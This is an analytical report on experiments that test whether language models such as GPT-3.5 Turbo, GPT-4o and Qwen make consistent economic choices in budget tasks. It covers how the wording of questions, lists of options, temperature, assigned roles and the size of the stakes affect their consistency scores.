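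The last column applies the share formula to the published estimates, with money today, money for oneself and meat as the goods that return 0.8. The predicted allocations differ by only about five points across the domains, although the domains involve very different choices. The weights are all between 0.50 and 0.52, and the curvatures are between 0.46 and 0.52. The weights are furthest from equal in the social domain, where the estimates imply that the model would keep about 52.5 of the 100 points for the decision maker if the return were the same for both people.

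For a human subject, these parameters would describe separate traits. The weight on today measures impatience, the weight on one's own money measures selfishness, and the weight on meat measures a taste for meat. Depending on the domain, $\rho$ describes a wish to spread payments over time, an aversion to risk, a trade-off between equality and the total payout, or how readily one food replaces the other.

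Economists have some reason to expect curvature to match across time and risk, since they often use one utility function for money in both settings. But when Andreoni and Sprenger tested the same students in both settings, the curvature from the time budgets was unrelated to the students' choices between gambles. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect the trade-off between meat and tomatoes to match the trade-off between today and next month.

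### How close the estimates are to a proportional split

A simpler explanation for the match is that the model responded mainly to the two returns and used much the same arithmetic whatever the returns represented. The proportional split corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and all four pairs of estimates lie close to those values. Chen and colleagues don't draw this comparison, but it follows from their published figures.

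The time estimates predict about 78 points on today at the practice returns of 0.8 and 0.2 dollars, while a proportional split would put 80 there. In its sample replies, the model put 75 points on today, 70 on meat, and 80 on itself in the social version. It said the 80/20 social split would "maximize" its own return, but that would have required all 100 points. These are single replies to questions that also asked for a reason, so they are only a loose check.

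The comparison also holds over the rest of the range of returns:

| Dollars per point, today / next month | Points on today from the time estimates | Points on today under a proportional split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0.1 | 88.5 | 90.9 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 77.6 | 80.0 |
| 0.8 / 0.4 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| 0.4 / 0.8 | 36.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 23.5 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 / 1.0 | 12.1 | 9.1 |

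The two columns differ by at most about 3.5 points. Nearly all of the gap is because the fitted formula gives slightly more even allocations, which resemble a proportional split shifted a little toward 50/50.

The match is close but not exact. The $\rho$ of 0.466 has a standard error of 0.003, so it is about eleven standard errors below 0.5, and the other three curvatures are each at least four standard errors from 0.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore did not calculate an exact proportional split in every round. But individual runs varied much more than these standard errors might suggest. The run-by-run estimates of $\rho$ for time averaged 0.468 with a standard deviation of 0.072, so many were above 0.5.

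No set of allocations from this task could distinguish someone with square-root utility and equal weights on the two dates, who would always choose a proportional split, from someone who just copied the ratio of the returns. The case for the arithmetic explanation rests on the match across domains and on how little the estimates changed when the researchers told the model to act as a young child, an elderly person, or someone with an elementary school or college education, among other roles. In the time task, $\alpha$ stayed between 0.503 and 0.505 and $\rho$ between 0.465 and 0.472. A model that was drawing on ideas about how different people treat money and waiting would probably have given the child and the elderly person different allocations. But a few words in the system message may have been too weak an instruction to have any effect.

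A small change to the task would separate the two explanations. Suppose the subject receives an extra 20 dollars today regardless of the allocation, and each point returns 0.5 dollars on either date. A subject with square-root utility who weights the dates equally would want the same total on both, so would put 30 points on today and 70 on next month, for 35 dollars on each date. A subject who only looks at the returns would still answer 50 and 50. One could also replace the one-month delay with ten years and see whether the allocations change.

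Even an estimate that isn't the product of simple arithmetic may not describe a stable preference. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) estimated risk attitudes for twelve models from their choices between assets described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and found every model risk averse. But moving an option to another position in the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly inferior third asset could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. There is no corresponding check on the time parameters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because Chen and colleagues judged its choices too inconsistent to estimate preferences at all under the inverted price wording or when it had to pick from a list of options. The values of 0.504 and 0.466 therefore apply only to the standard price wording.

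### Low discounting can coexist with costly choices

With an $\alpha$ of about 0.5, the model did not treat a dollar today and a dollar next month as interchangeable. Suppose a point returns 0.2 dollars today or 0.8 dollars next month. The fitted formula puts 23.5 points on today, which return 4.70 dollars. Those points would have returned 18.80 dollars next month, so the model gives up four later dollars for each dollar it receives today.

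Although this choice looks extremely impatient on its own, the formula implies almost the same sacrifice in the other direction when the returns are reversed, giving up about 18 dollars today to receive 4.50 next month. The model's estimated utility function accounts for both choices through curvature, which represents a strong preference for having some money on each date. Andreoni and Sprenger designed divisible budgets to separate this preference from impatience, and the time task does so here.

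The estimate of $\rho$ also depends on how much other money the decision maker is assumed to have. Chen and colleagues assumed no other income on either date. Andreoni and Sprenger tried several assumptions for their students, and with one estimation method their curvature parameter fell from 0.897 to 0.706 when they added the students' average daily spending of about 7 dollars to each payment. There is no way to tell which assumption is right for an imaginary decision maker with no stated income.

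### What a single delay cannot separate

Economists often describe discounting with two numbers. One is a constant factor $\delta$ for each month of delay. The other is a factor $\beta$ that applies once to any payment that isn't immediate, and a $\beta$ below 1 means present bias. A dollar in $k$ months is then worth $\beta\delta^k$ of a dollar today. In Andreoni and Sprenger's version of the demand condition, rewritten in the notation used here, these two factors take the place of the weights:

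$$\ln\frac{x_{\text{sooner}}}{x_{\text{later}}} = -\frac{1}{1-\rho}\Big[\ln(1+i) + k\ln\delta + \ln\beta \ \text{(only if the sooner date is today)}\Big],$$

where $i$ is the interest that the budget offers for waiting from the sooner date to the later one. Andreoni and Sprenger changed the interest to learn about $\rho$, the length of the delay to learn about $\delta$, and the starting date to learn about $\beta$.

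Chen and colleagues changed only the interest, so the last two terms always appeared together as a single constant. Their $\alpha$ therefore gives only the product $\beta\delta \approx 0.984$. If $\beta$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.984, the subject discounts in the ordinary way, at about 21 percent a year, and would value a dollar in twelve months at about 0.83 of a dollar today. If $\delta$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.984, the subject takes off 1.6 percent for any delay, however long, and would value that dollar at 0.984. Both subjects would make exactly the same allocations in this task.

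If payments today were in cash and later ones by check, valuing a check 1.6 percent less than cash would also be enough to explain the whole estimate. Andreoni and Sprenger avoided this problem by delivering every payment, even those due the same day, as a check to the student's campus mailbox. They also split a 10-dollar participation fee between the two dates, so that each student received two checks whatever they chose.

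Later researchers have asked models about several delays, using choices between two dated payments instead of divisible budgets. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used delays of 1 to 60 months and found that GPT-4o's choices fit a curve in which discounting slows with time better than one with a constant rate. *Artificial Finance* (2025) reports separate estimates of $\beta$ and $\delta$ for seven models, some with a $\delta$ above 1, meaning that waiting made a payment more valuable. A single delay gives only one point on the discount curve, so a curve of any of these shapes could fit it.

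The divisible-budget task has provided less new evidence about time. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models, but only for risk and for money shared with another person. Its results therefore don't update the estimates of GPT-3.5 Turbo's time parameters.

### Few budgets near realistic interest rates

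The returns add to the difficulty. If a point returns $M$ dollars today and $N$ dollars next month, waiting a month earns interest of $N/M - 1$. Returns could range from 0.1 to 1, so the monthly interest rate could be anywhere from −90 to 900 percent. The rate was negative in about half the rounds, meaning that a point returned less next month than today.

The researchers rounded returns to two decimals, so the smallest positive rate they could offer was 1.00/0.99 − 1, or about 1 percent a month. That is nearly 13 percent a year, well above what an ordinary savings account pays. Most rounds had rates much further from everyday ones. If the draws were uniform over the permitted range, one date returned at least 1.76 times as much per point as the other in half of all rounds. On the same assumption, the two returns were within 10 percent of each other in only about one round in ten, or two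 or three in a run of 25, and even a 10 percent monthly rate compounds to more than 200 percent a year.

If a subject puts everything on the date with the higher discounted value, only rounds with nearly equal returns provide precise information about its patience. Subjects with discount rates of 5 percent and 50 percent a year would make the same choice in almost every other round. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually divided its points, so every round contributed to the estimate of $\alpha$. But the contribution from rounds with very unequal returns depends on the power function being exactly right across a tenfold range of relative prices in each direction. If the model's choices departed from that function slightly more when returns were high today than when they were high next month, the estimate could show a small amount of impatience or patience as a result. Such a distortion could create or hide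 an effect of seven-tenths of a point.

Andreoni and Sprenger's interest rates were also high, with a lowest positive rate of about 20 percent a year, but a token on the later date always returned between one and two times as much as a token on the sooner date. This suited their aim of measuring discounting. It also meant that no two of their budget lines for the same pair of dates crossed, so they couldn't use those choices to test GARP. Chen and colleagues needed lines that crossed often and at very different slopes, which gave them a demanding test of consistency but a poor measure of discounting. To test consistency and measure discounting in the same model, a researcher could keep the 25 crossing budgets and add a second set with nearly equal returns, several delays and some sooner dates that are also in the future.

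## How wording and answer format change the scores

GPT-3.5 Turbo's near-perfect scores all came from questions in the standard price wording, such as "1 point returns 0.8 dollars". Chen and colleagues also tested the model on budgets drawn the same way but presented in two other forms, and its consistency fell sharply in every domain under both.

The inverted price wording gives the number of points needed to get 1 dollar, instead of the number of dollars each point returns. For example, a standard price of 0.8 dollars today for each point becomes 1 dollar today for every 1.25 points. The researchers rounded these figures to two decimals, which changes a price by at most half a percent, so the budget lines are practically the same.

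In the listed-option version, the model was asked to choose the best of 11 pairs of dollar amounts instead of dividing points. The pairs were spaced ten points apart on the budget line, but the list showed only the dollars for each date, not the points or returns. A run of 25 rounds contained 275 pairs, or 550 amounts, compared with 50 returns in the standard version.

| Domain | Mean CCEI, standard wording | Mean CCEI, inverted wording (runs below 0.9) | Mean CCEI, 11 listed options (runs below 0.9) |
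|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 (48%) | 0.908 (32%) |
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 (34%) | 0.843 (51%) |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.698 (88%) | 0.871 (33%) |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 (49%) | 0.780 (55%) |

Random choice on these budgets scores about 0.72, so the drops in score are larger than they look. Under inverted wording, the time score is a little under 60 percent of the way from random choice to perfect consistency, compared with about 99 percent for the standard score. The mean score for social choices under inverted wording is 0.698, which is below the random-choice mean of 0.722.

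The model's response to prices weakened too, which moved its mean rank correlations between relative price and relative quantity away from −1:

| Domain | Standard wording | Inverted wording | 11 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −0.966 | −0.116 | −0.497 |
| Risk | −0.984 | −0.053 | −0.589 |
| Social | −0.951 | 0.267 | −0.519 |
| Food | −0.992 | −0.449 | −0.533 |

The positive figure for social choices means that, on average, the model gave relatively more money to whichever person's dollars cost more points.

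### One budget, two answers

Before the scored rounds, the researchers asked test questions that included the same time budget in both wordings. Under the standard wording, the model put 75 points on today, for 60 dollars today and 5 dollars next month. Under the inverted wording, it put 40 points on today, for 32 dollars today and 12 dollars next month, which is 28 dollars less today and 7 dollars more next month.

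The model correctly converted the inverted price of 1.25 points per dollar into 0.8 dollars per point and worked out both payments correctly, but its choice didn't reflect the result. It gave next month the larger share and explained this as "betting on the potential to earn more returns in the future", even though a point allocated to next month returned only a quarter as much as one allocated to today. In the scored rounds it had even less opportunity to work anything out, since the instructions told it to give only the two numbers of points.

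Together, these two answers do not violate GARP. Each bundle costs exactly 100 points at the stated prices, so a subject who was indifferent between them could choose either. A model could even answer every question differently under the two wordings and still score 1 under both, because researchers score each run separately. The low scores therefore mean that the model's 25 answers were also inconsistent with one another within a single run, under a single wording.

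In sample replies from other domains, inverted wording raised the model's allocation to meat from 70 points to 80, and the amount it kept for itself in the social version from 80 points to all 100. Both changes favor the option with the better return, the opposite of the change in the time version. These are single replies to questions that also asked for a reason, so they illustrate the instability but don't measure it.

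### Did the model fall back on even splits?

Chen and colleagues conjecture that in these less familiar formats the model fell back on simple answers, such as an even split of the points or the first or last option in a list. This is plausible for some individual answers, but it doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a subject who always splits the points evenly, or always picks the last option, has a CCEI of 1.

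The correlations also suggest that even splits were not the main response under inverted wording. Always splitting evenly gives a correlation of −1, but the time runs averaged −0.116. If even splits were common, the other answers must have gone strongly against prices to bring the average so close to zero.

Random choice would not produce that figure either. A subject who picks a random allocation on each budget line still tends to get more dollars from the good that returns more dollars per point. If returns are drawn uniformly from the permitted range, such a subject would average a correlation of about −0.4. The model's correlations for time and risk were much closer to zero, even though corner allocations made up fewer than 3 percent of its choices under inverted wording. It must therefore have tended to put more points on the good that returned fewer dollars per point, as it did in the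 sample reply for time.

A habit of giving more points to the good with the larger number in the question would explain this tendency. Under the standard wording, the numbers are returns, and dividing points in proportion to them gives the proportional split that the model's baseline choices resembled. Under the inverted wording, the numbers are prices. In the sample question they are 1.25 and 5, so dividing 100 points in proportion to them puts 20 on today and 80 on next month, which returns 16 dollars on each date. The same arithmetic therefore produces the equal-dollars rule, under which the ratio of the two payments stays the same whatever the prices are.

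The equal-dollars rule also satisfies GARP, so applying it exactly would not produce the low scores. Something must have varied within the runs. The model may have switched between rules, for instance by dividing points in proportion to the printed numbers in some rounds and converting the prices first in others. Suppose a point returns 0.66 dollars today or 0.33 next month in one round, and the model splits its 100 points in proportion to the returns, for 44 dollars now and 11 later. In another round a point returns 1 dollar today or 0.25 next month, and the model equalizes the payments at 20 dollars each. Either answer makes sense alone, but the second bundle would have taken only about 91 points in the first round, and the first bundle only 88 in the second. The two answers therefore contradict each other, and the CCEI is about 0.91.

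Following a single bad rule could lower the score just as much, without any switching. In the earlier example of bundles A and B, the subject put 80 of the 100 points on the date where a dollar cost 2 points instead of 1, whichever date that was, and had a CCEI of 0.80. Anyone who gives the date with the larger printed price more than its proportional share of the points will make choices like these. This may partly explain the result in the social domain, where the correlation was positive and the score fell below that of random choice.

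The researchers' plots of individual runs suggest that no single rule explains all of them. In the two altered formats, some runs show ordinary downward-sloping demand curves, others cluster in the middle or at the edges, and a few slope upward. A cluster in the middle means nearly equal quantities of the two goods whatever the prices, as the equal-dollars rule would produce. Under inverted wording, the correlations for time averaged near zero but had a standard deviation of 0.325 across runs, so some runs responded to prices in the opposite direction from others. One could separate the explanations by counting how many allocations in each run match each rule.

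### Choosing from a list

The conjecture about first and last options fits the evidence better. Under the standard wording, fewer than 3 percent of choices put everything on one good. With 11 listed options, between 73.6 and 99.3 percent did, depending on the domain. The list ran from everything on one good to everything on the other, so these corner allocations were the first and last options.

A subject who always takes the end with more dollars has a CCEI of 1, so choosing an end isn't a mistake in itself. That subject makes only two kinds of choice, so the rank correlation cannot reach −1, but it would still be close to −0.87 if the ends count as the highest and lowest ranks. For a subject who picked an end at random, the correlation would average about 0. The time figure of −0.497 is roughly what we would expect from a subject who took the better-paying end in four out of five rounds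 and the other end in the rest.

A few such lapses can lower the score a lot. Suppose the ends of the list in one round are 50 dollars today and 90 dollars next month, and the model takes the 50 today. In another round the ends are 90 dollars today and 50 next month, and it takes the 50 next month. In each round, the model could have bought what it chose in the other with only about 56 of the 100 points, so the CCEI is 0.56. Contradictions between allocations nearer the middle of the list are usually much smaller. This helps explain how the food score could fall to 0.780 while the correlation for food stayed at −0.533.

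The model's answers to the test questions did not show this preference for the ends. In the time, social and food versions, the researchers asked it to choose between 40 of the first good with 10 of the second, and 72 of the first with 2 of the second. In the sample replies it chose 40 and 10 every time, which is what an even split of the points would buy. For time, it argued that the extra money next month "makes the total reward more attractive in the long run", although its choice totalled 50 dollars and the alternative 74. All three questions listed the 40 and 10 pair first, so these replies could reflect a preference for balance or a habit of taking the first option.

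The order of the options creates the same ambiguity in the scored rounds. The first option always put the whole budget on next month and the last always put it all on today, so a preference for a position in the list would look like a preference for a date. Shuffling the options would separate the two.

### A missing bracket in the formula for the options

The appendix describes the 11 options with a formula that cannot be right. For returns of $M$ dollars today and $N$ dollars next month, it gives option $i$ as

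$$\text{today} = 10(i-1)M, \qquad \text{next month} = 100 - 10(i-1)N.$$

At returns of 0.8 today and 0.2 next month, the first option without a bracket in the formula would be 100 dollars next month, and the last would be 80 dollars on each date. But 100 points can buy at most 20 dollars next month. Adding the bracket changes the second amount to $[100 - 10(i-1)]N$, and the options then follow the budget line from 20 dollars next month to 80 dollars today.

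In a later summary of the work, Chen and colleagues describe the options as lying "on the same budget line", which also supports the corrected formula. The pairs in the test question, 40 with 10 and 72 with 2, fit that formula at returns of 0.8 and 0.2, but they don't fit the printed one.

The scores also indicate that the researchers can't have used the printed formula both to generate and to score the options. Under that formula, every list would begin with the same option, nothing today and 100 dollars next month, and all the budget lines would meet only at that point. No two choices could then contradict each other except through an exact tie, so every subject, human or model, would have a CCEI of 1. The model's runs averaged between 0.780 and 0.908.

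### Could 11 options be too few?

A coarse list of options can make a perfectly consistent subject look inconsistent, because the scoring assumes that every combination of payments on the budget line was available. For example, a person may always want the smaller of the two payments to be as large as possible. If each point returns 0.28 dollars today or 1 dollar next month, their best listed option is 22.4 dollars today and 20 next month. If the returns are reversed, it is 20 dollars today and 22.4 next month. Each combination would have required only about 94 of the 100 points in the other round, so the two choices violate GARP, with a CCEI of 0.94. But neither combination was on the other round's list, and the person followed their preferences both times.

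The coarseness of the list cannot explain much of the fall in the model's score. The model's baseline choices resembled a proportional split, and neither rounding such a split to the nearest ten points nor taking the nearest listed option ever creates a violation. Coarseness also matters only when a subject wants something between two listed options, and the model mostly chose the ends of the list, which are the same whether the list has 11 options or 1,000.

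If 11 options were too few for a fair test, the scores of people who faced the same kind of lists should also have fallen substantially.

### How people responded to the same changes

Chen and colleagues gave the tasks to 347 people in the United States in July 2023, assigning each at random to the standard wording, the inverted wording or the listed options. They then pooled the scores of people and GPT-3.5 Turbo across the four domains in a regression. This separates the effect of a format on people from any additional effect on the model:

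| Change from the standard wording | Effect on people's CCEI (standard error) | Additional effect on GPT's CCEI (standard error) | GPT's total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted price wording | −0.027 (0.007) | −0.127 (0.010) | −0.154 |
| 11 listed options | −0.009 (0.007) | −0.138 (0.011) | −0.147 |

The effect of the lists on people is too small to distinguish from zero, so the coarse list probably doesn't explain the model's drop of 0.147. The inverted wording made people slightly but clearly less consistent, and the model's consistency fell almost six times as much. Since this wording barely alters the budgets, a natural explanation for people's drop is the extra effort of dividing by a price.

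Under the standard wording, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.024 higher than people on average. The regression implies that it scored 0.103 lower under the inverted wording and 0.114 lower with listed options. Whether the model or people appeared more consistent therefore depended on the wording and answer format.

The drop in score differed widely between domains. Under the inverted wording, the model's score fell by 0.299 for social choices and by only 0.097 to 0.113 in the other three domains. Without social choices, the average fall would have been about 0.105 instead of 0.154. With listed options, the score fell most for food, by 0.219, and least for time, by 0.089.

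People's responses to prices also held up much better than GPT's. The rank correlation for people weakened by 0.045 under the inverted wording and by 0.079 with the lists. GPT's weakened by 0.828 more than people's under the inverted wording and by 0.360 more with the lists.

The listed-option condition changed several things at once, which limits what it can show about the cause. The model had to pick an option instead of dividing a budget, the question no longer stated the returns per point, and it contained far more numbers. The missing returns may matter most if the baseline scores came from copying their ratio, since a list of dollar amounts doesn't state that ratio. A researcher could test this by printing the returns above the same 11 options.

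### Temperature and assigned roles

Chen and colleagues report in their published abstract that changing the randomness setting or the demographic information made almost no difference to the model's performance.

Raising the temperature left the average scores much the same and caused no significant change in the estimated preferences, but it made results vary more between runs. For the time task, the standard deviation of the weight on today rose from 0.020 to 0.032 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.033 at 1, while the average stayed within 0.001 of its baseline.

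The eight assigned roles differed in sex, age, education or ethnicity (Asian or African American). None significantly changed the model's CCEI or its response to prices.

People's scores varied somewhat with their characteristics. Across all formats and domains, participants who were not white scored 0.031 lower on average than white participants. Those under 25 scored 0.014 lower than the middle age group and those over 54 scored 0.009 lower, though the evidence for the age differences is weak. Sex and education made no detectable difference. Assigning roles to the model reproduced none of this variation.

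In an earlier draft, Chen and colleagues took the lack of any effect from temperature or role as a sign that the model's decision quality was free of algorithmic bias. That conclusion covers only the standard price wording, because they varied temperature and role one at a time from the baseline. The model scored 0.997 or more at baseline, where it was applying a stable procedure that a different role or a little randomness did not disturb. It had no such procedure under the inverted wording, so a role or a higher temperature might have had more influence there.

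## Scores of later models and the effect of test procedure

Two large models tested two years later did not have GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with listed options, although they were given an easier version of the list. Nobody appears to have tested any later model with the inverted price wording, which produced GPT-3.5 Turbo's lowest score.

Most of the evidence comes from a July 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2023 experiment. They gave the risk and social budgets to four newer models. The two large ones were OpenAI's GPT-4o (November 2024 version) and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (numbers adjusted in training). The other two, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, have about 8 and 7 billion. None of the four was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, and all are old by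 the standards of late 2026.

In the baseline condition, the researchers asked one question at a time in the standard price wording and accepted any division of the 100 points. They used each model's default temperature and collected 100 runs per model in each domain. They then changed one feature of the procedure at a time. The table gives the mean CCEI for the baseline and the two changes that mattered most:

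| Model | Risk: baseline | Risk: all 25 questions at once | Risk: 21 listed options | Social: baseline | Social: all 25 questions at once | Social: 21 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

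The baseline task is too easy for its scores to rank the large models. If an average over 100 runs rounds to 1.000, the runs together fell short of perfect scores by at most 0.05, the shortfall of a single run at 0.95. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 0.998 for risk and 0.997 for social choices, and GPT-4o's baseline social score was slightly lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The small models did worse but still scored fairly well. If random choice scores about 0.72 here, as it did on the 2023 budgets, Llama's 0.953 for risk is about five-sixths of the way from random choice to perfect consistency.

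At a temperature of 1, almost 10 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were invalid, whereas GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen gave valid answers in all their baseline runs. Llama failed in only one run. The newer prompts specified a rigid answer template, which may have helped.

### One question at a time or all 25 together

Researchers can ask a model 25 questions in two ways. In a multi-turn dialogue, they send the questions one at a time, each with the whole conversation so far. In a single-turn dialogue, they send all 25 questions in one message and the model answers them in one reply.

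This choice changed the small models' scores a great deal but had little effect on the large models. Qwen's risk score fell from 0.980 to 0.739 in the single-turn version, barely above the 2023 figure for random choice. Llama did worst in the social domain, where its score fell from 0.968 to 0.756. GPT-4o's social score rose slightly, from 0.994 to 1.000, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.999 to 1.000. Both increases were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues report that six of their comparisons, or 75 percent, were sensitive to the type of dialogue, and these two improvements are among the six.

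The 2025 study classifies the 2023 experiment as single-turn. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore got its near-perfect scores under the procedure that was harder for Llama and Qwen, two models released more than a year later. The large and small models in the 2025 study came out within about nine months of one another, so size is a more plausible explanation for the gap than age. But there were only two models of each size, and all four came from different companies, so differences in training could also be responsible.

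The researchers suggest that a single-turn dialogue gives a model less support for reasoning step by step. Another, simpler explanation is that the small models mixed up the rounds. In both procedures a model has access to its earlier answers while it writes the next one, but in the single-turn version all 25 questions come first, so each answer is further from its question. The answer template had fields for the two numbers of points but none for the round number or the returns, so the model had to keep count of the rounds.

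Losing count of the rounds would greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a model always puts everything on the asset with the higher return, which earns a perfect score. In one round asset A returns 0.8 dollars per point and asset B returns 0.2, and in another the returns are reversed. If the model swaps its answers to these two rounds, it appears to have bought 20 dollars of the worse asset each time. In each round, buying the bundle it chose in the other would have taken only 25 of the 100 points, so the CCEI drops from 1 to 0.25 or less. If a model skipped one question, every later answer would be scored against the wrong returns. One could check for this by rescoring the answers against the returns from neighboring rounds, or by asking the model to write the round number next to each answer.

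If this explanation is right, the low single-turn scores reflect mistakes in keeping track of the task more than unstable preferences. Such mistakes would still matter to anyone who wants a small model to handle a batch of decisions in one request.

### An easier version of the list

When choosing from listed options, both small models again became less consistent, but the large ones did not. GPT-4o scored 1.000 for risk and 0.996 for social choices. DeepSeek-V3's social score fell from 0.999 to 0.994, which was not quite statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o "has eliminated the negative impact of discrete choices".

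This conclusion relies on a comparison between two studies that asked the list questions differently. The 2023 study had GPT-3.5 Turbo choose among 11 pairs of dollar amounts, without stating the returns per point. The 2025 study listed 21 divisions of the points themselves, from 0 and 100 to 100 and 0 in steps of five, and still stated the returns. A model could therefore work out its allocation as in the baseline and then pick the nearest option. The 2025 study also asked the list questions one at a time, whereas the 2023 study asked them all together.

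So the large models passed an easier test than the one GPT-3.5 Turbo failed. They may well pass the original too, particularly as answering 25 questions at once didn't hurt either model's scores. But the researchers never combined a list with a single-turn dialogue, and they never gave GPT-4o the list of bare dollar amounts. The result for the small models is more secure, since their scores fell even when the prompt stated the returns.

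### Roles, payment rules and larger stakes

Assigned roles did not significantly affect consistency in any of the four models. The researchers tested 14 roles in two domains, and none of the 112 comparisons with the baseline was significant. Eight of the roles were the demographic ones from 2023, and six were new occupations. For each occupation, the system message also listed the job's core and supplementary tasks, such as proving relationships between quantities and designing encryption systems for a mathematician. The same kinds of role did change the models' behavior in other economic games.

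Temperature made no significant difference at any setting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Removing the worked example from the instructions had no effect on risk choices, but in the social domain it lowered the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen and slightly raised GPT-4o's.

Economists usually pay participants for one randomly chosen decision so that each decision matters. A model cannot spend money, so the researchers could only describe such a rule in the prompt. Removing the description lowered GPT-4o's risk score by 0.004, and they found no substantial effect on any of the models.

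In the risk version, however, removing the payment rule came with a second change. The baseline prompt included an instruction to find solutions that "maximize your payoff", while the prompt without a payment rule called for the ones "you like most", as in the 2023 prompt. An instruction to maximize the payoff could lead a model to put everything on the asset with the higher return, which is one of the mechanical rules that always scores 1. GPT-4o's baseline score of 1.000 might therefore have been partly due to the instruction. But it still scored about 0.996 without the instruction, which is fairly good evidence that its consistency didn't depend on it. Wang and colleagues report only consistency scores for these budgets, with no estimates of $\alpha$ or $\rho$, so their results don't show whether its allocations changed.

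Raising the stakes produced a stranger result. The researchers multiplied all the returns by 10, 100 or 1,000, so that in the last case a point was worth hundreds of dollars. Qwen's consistency fell at each step:

| Returns multiplied by | Qwen's mean CCEI, risk | Qwen's mean CCEI, social |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 0.932 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.968 |
| 1,000 | 0.802 | 0.935 |

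Multiplying every return by the same number does not make the test any harder. If $a_i$ is the share of points on the first good in round $i$ and the returns are $M_i$ and $N_i$, then the cost of round $j$'s bundle at round $i$'s prices, as a share of the budget, is

$$a_j\frac{M_j}{M_i} + (1-a_j)\frac{N_j}{N_i}.$$

The same 25 divisions of points would get the same CCEI at any stake, because a common factor cancels out of both fractions. A person might become more cautious when thousands of dollars are at risk, but all the rounds in a run have the same stakes, so that caution wouldn't make their choices more or less consistent.

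Qwen must have divided its points differently, and more erratically, when the numbers were larger. One possible reason is that the worked example in the prompt still used returns of 0.8 and 0.2 dollars while the questions used numbers in the hundreds. The change in units should have been irrelevant, but it removed about two-thirds of Qwen's lead over random choice in the risk domain. Qwen had looked almost perfectly consistent at baseline, yet this failure is similar to GPT-3.5 Turbo's under the inverted wording.

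### Specialist roles and a score of 0.127

One study reports far lower scores than any of these. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave budget tasks to o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and used instructions to cast it as a biotechnology expert, an economist or an unspecialized "basic agent". Wen concludes that specialization conflicts with economic rationality. The published figures are:

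| Subject | GARP violations | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (attributed to the 2023 study) | 3 | 0.873 |
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent (new) | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

The two specialist scores are far below the score of about 0.72 that random choice gets. Confusion alone would not normally produce such low scores, because they require choices that contradict each other much more severely than random points on each budget line do.

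The biotechnology expert's score is also hard to reconcile with the number of violations beside it. If that column counts runs out of 100, as its values suggest, then 12 runs passed GARP and had a CCEI of 1. For the average over 100 runs to be 0.127, the other 88 runs must total 0.7, or about 0.008 each. But with the original range of returns, from 0.1 to 1, a run that spends all its points cannot score below 0.1. Even if the column counts something else, a run can score 0.127 only if the first good returned at least 0.79 per point and the second at most 0.13 in one round, and the reverse in another. With returns drawn uniformly from the original range, fewer than one run in twenty would contain both rounds.

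Wen may have used more extreme prices, since the design includes "high-risk" rounds in which prices vary widely. A scoring error seems at least as likely. According to the task description, the agents choose either a quantity to buy or a ratio for dividing the budget, and mistaking one for the other would produce meaningless scores.

The GPT figure of 0.873 has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues reported averages of 0.997 or more under the standard wording, and none of their averages under the two altered formats was 0.873. The figure also conflicts with the rest of its row, because if only 3 runs in 100 violated GARP, the average could not be below 0.97. Andrews correctly gives the original GPT average as above 0.997 but cites Wen's finding about specialist roles without mentioning the discrepancy.

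It is also unclear what Wen tested. Wen describes the basic agent in one place as o1-mini with a general role and in another as a set of simple decision rules. The results list this agent twice, with different scores and no explanation. Wen says the reported rank correlation measures how closely each agent agrees with the human subjects, but the human subjects themselves have a correlation of −0.75. In the 2023 study, this statistic measured how quantities responded to prices.

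These problems make the scores unusable as evidence that specialist roles destroy consistency. In the better-documented tests from the 2025 study, six occupational roles with detailed task lists had no significant effect on any of the four models. That study did not include o1-mini, so roles could still have a real effect on that model, but someone would need to repeat the experiment and publish the allocations to find out.

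### A consistency test for moral questions

Seror (2025) applies the same logic to opinions in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*. The study asked 39 models to rate their agreement, from 0 to 5, with five moral propositions, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone pain, or to use personal data without consent for a large social benefit. In each of 161 rounds, a "budget" limited which combinations of ratings a model could give, so that changing one rating forced a change in others. Some of the prices were negative because, unlike a shopper who wants more of every good, a person doesn't necessarily want to agree as strongly as possible with every proposition.

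Language models often made arithmetic errors when they had to find a permitted combination themselves, so Seror listed 100 permitted combinations in each round for the model to choose from. A list this short might omit the combination that a consistent model would otherwise choose. Seror therefore compared each model's consistency with that of simulated subjects choosing at random from the same lists, rather than requiring the answers to satisfy GARP.

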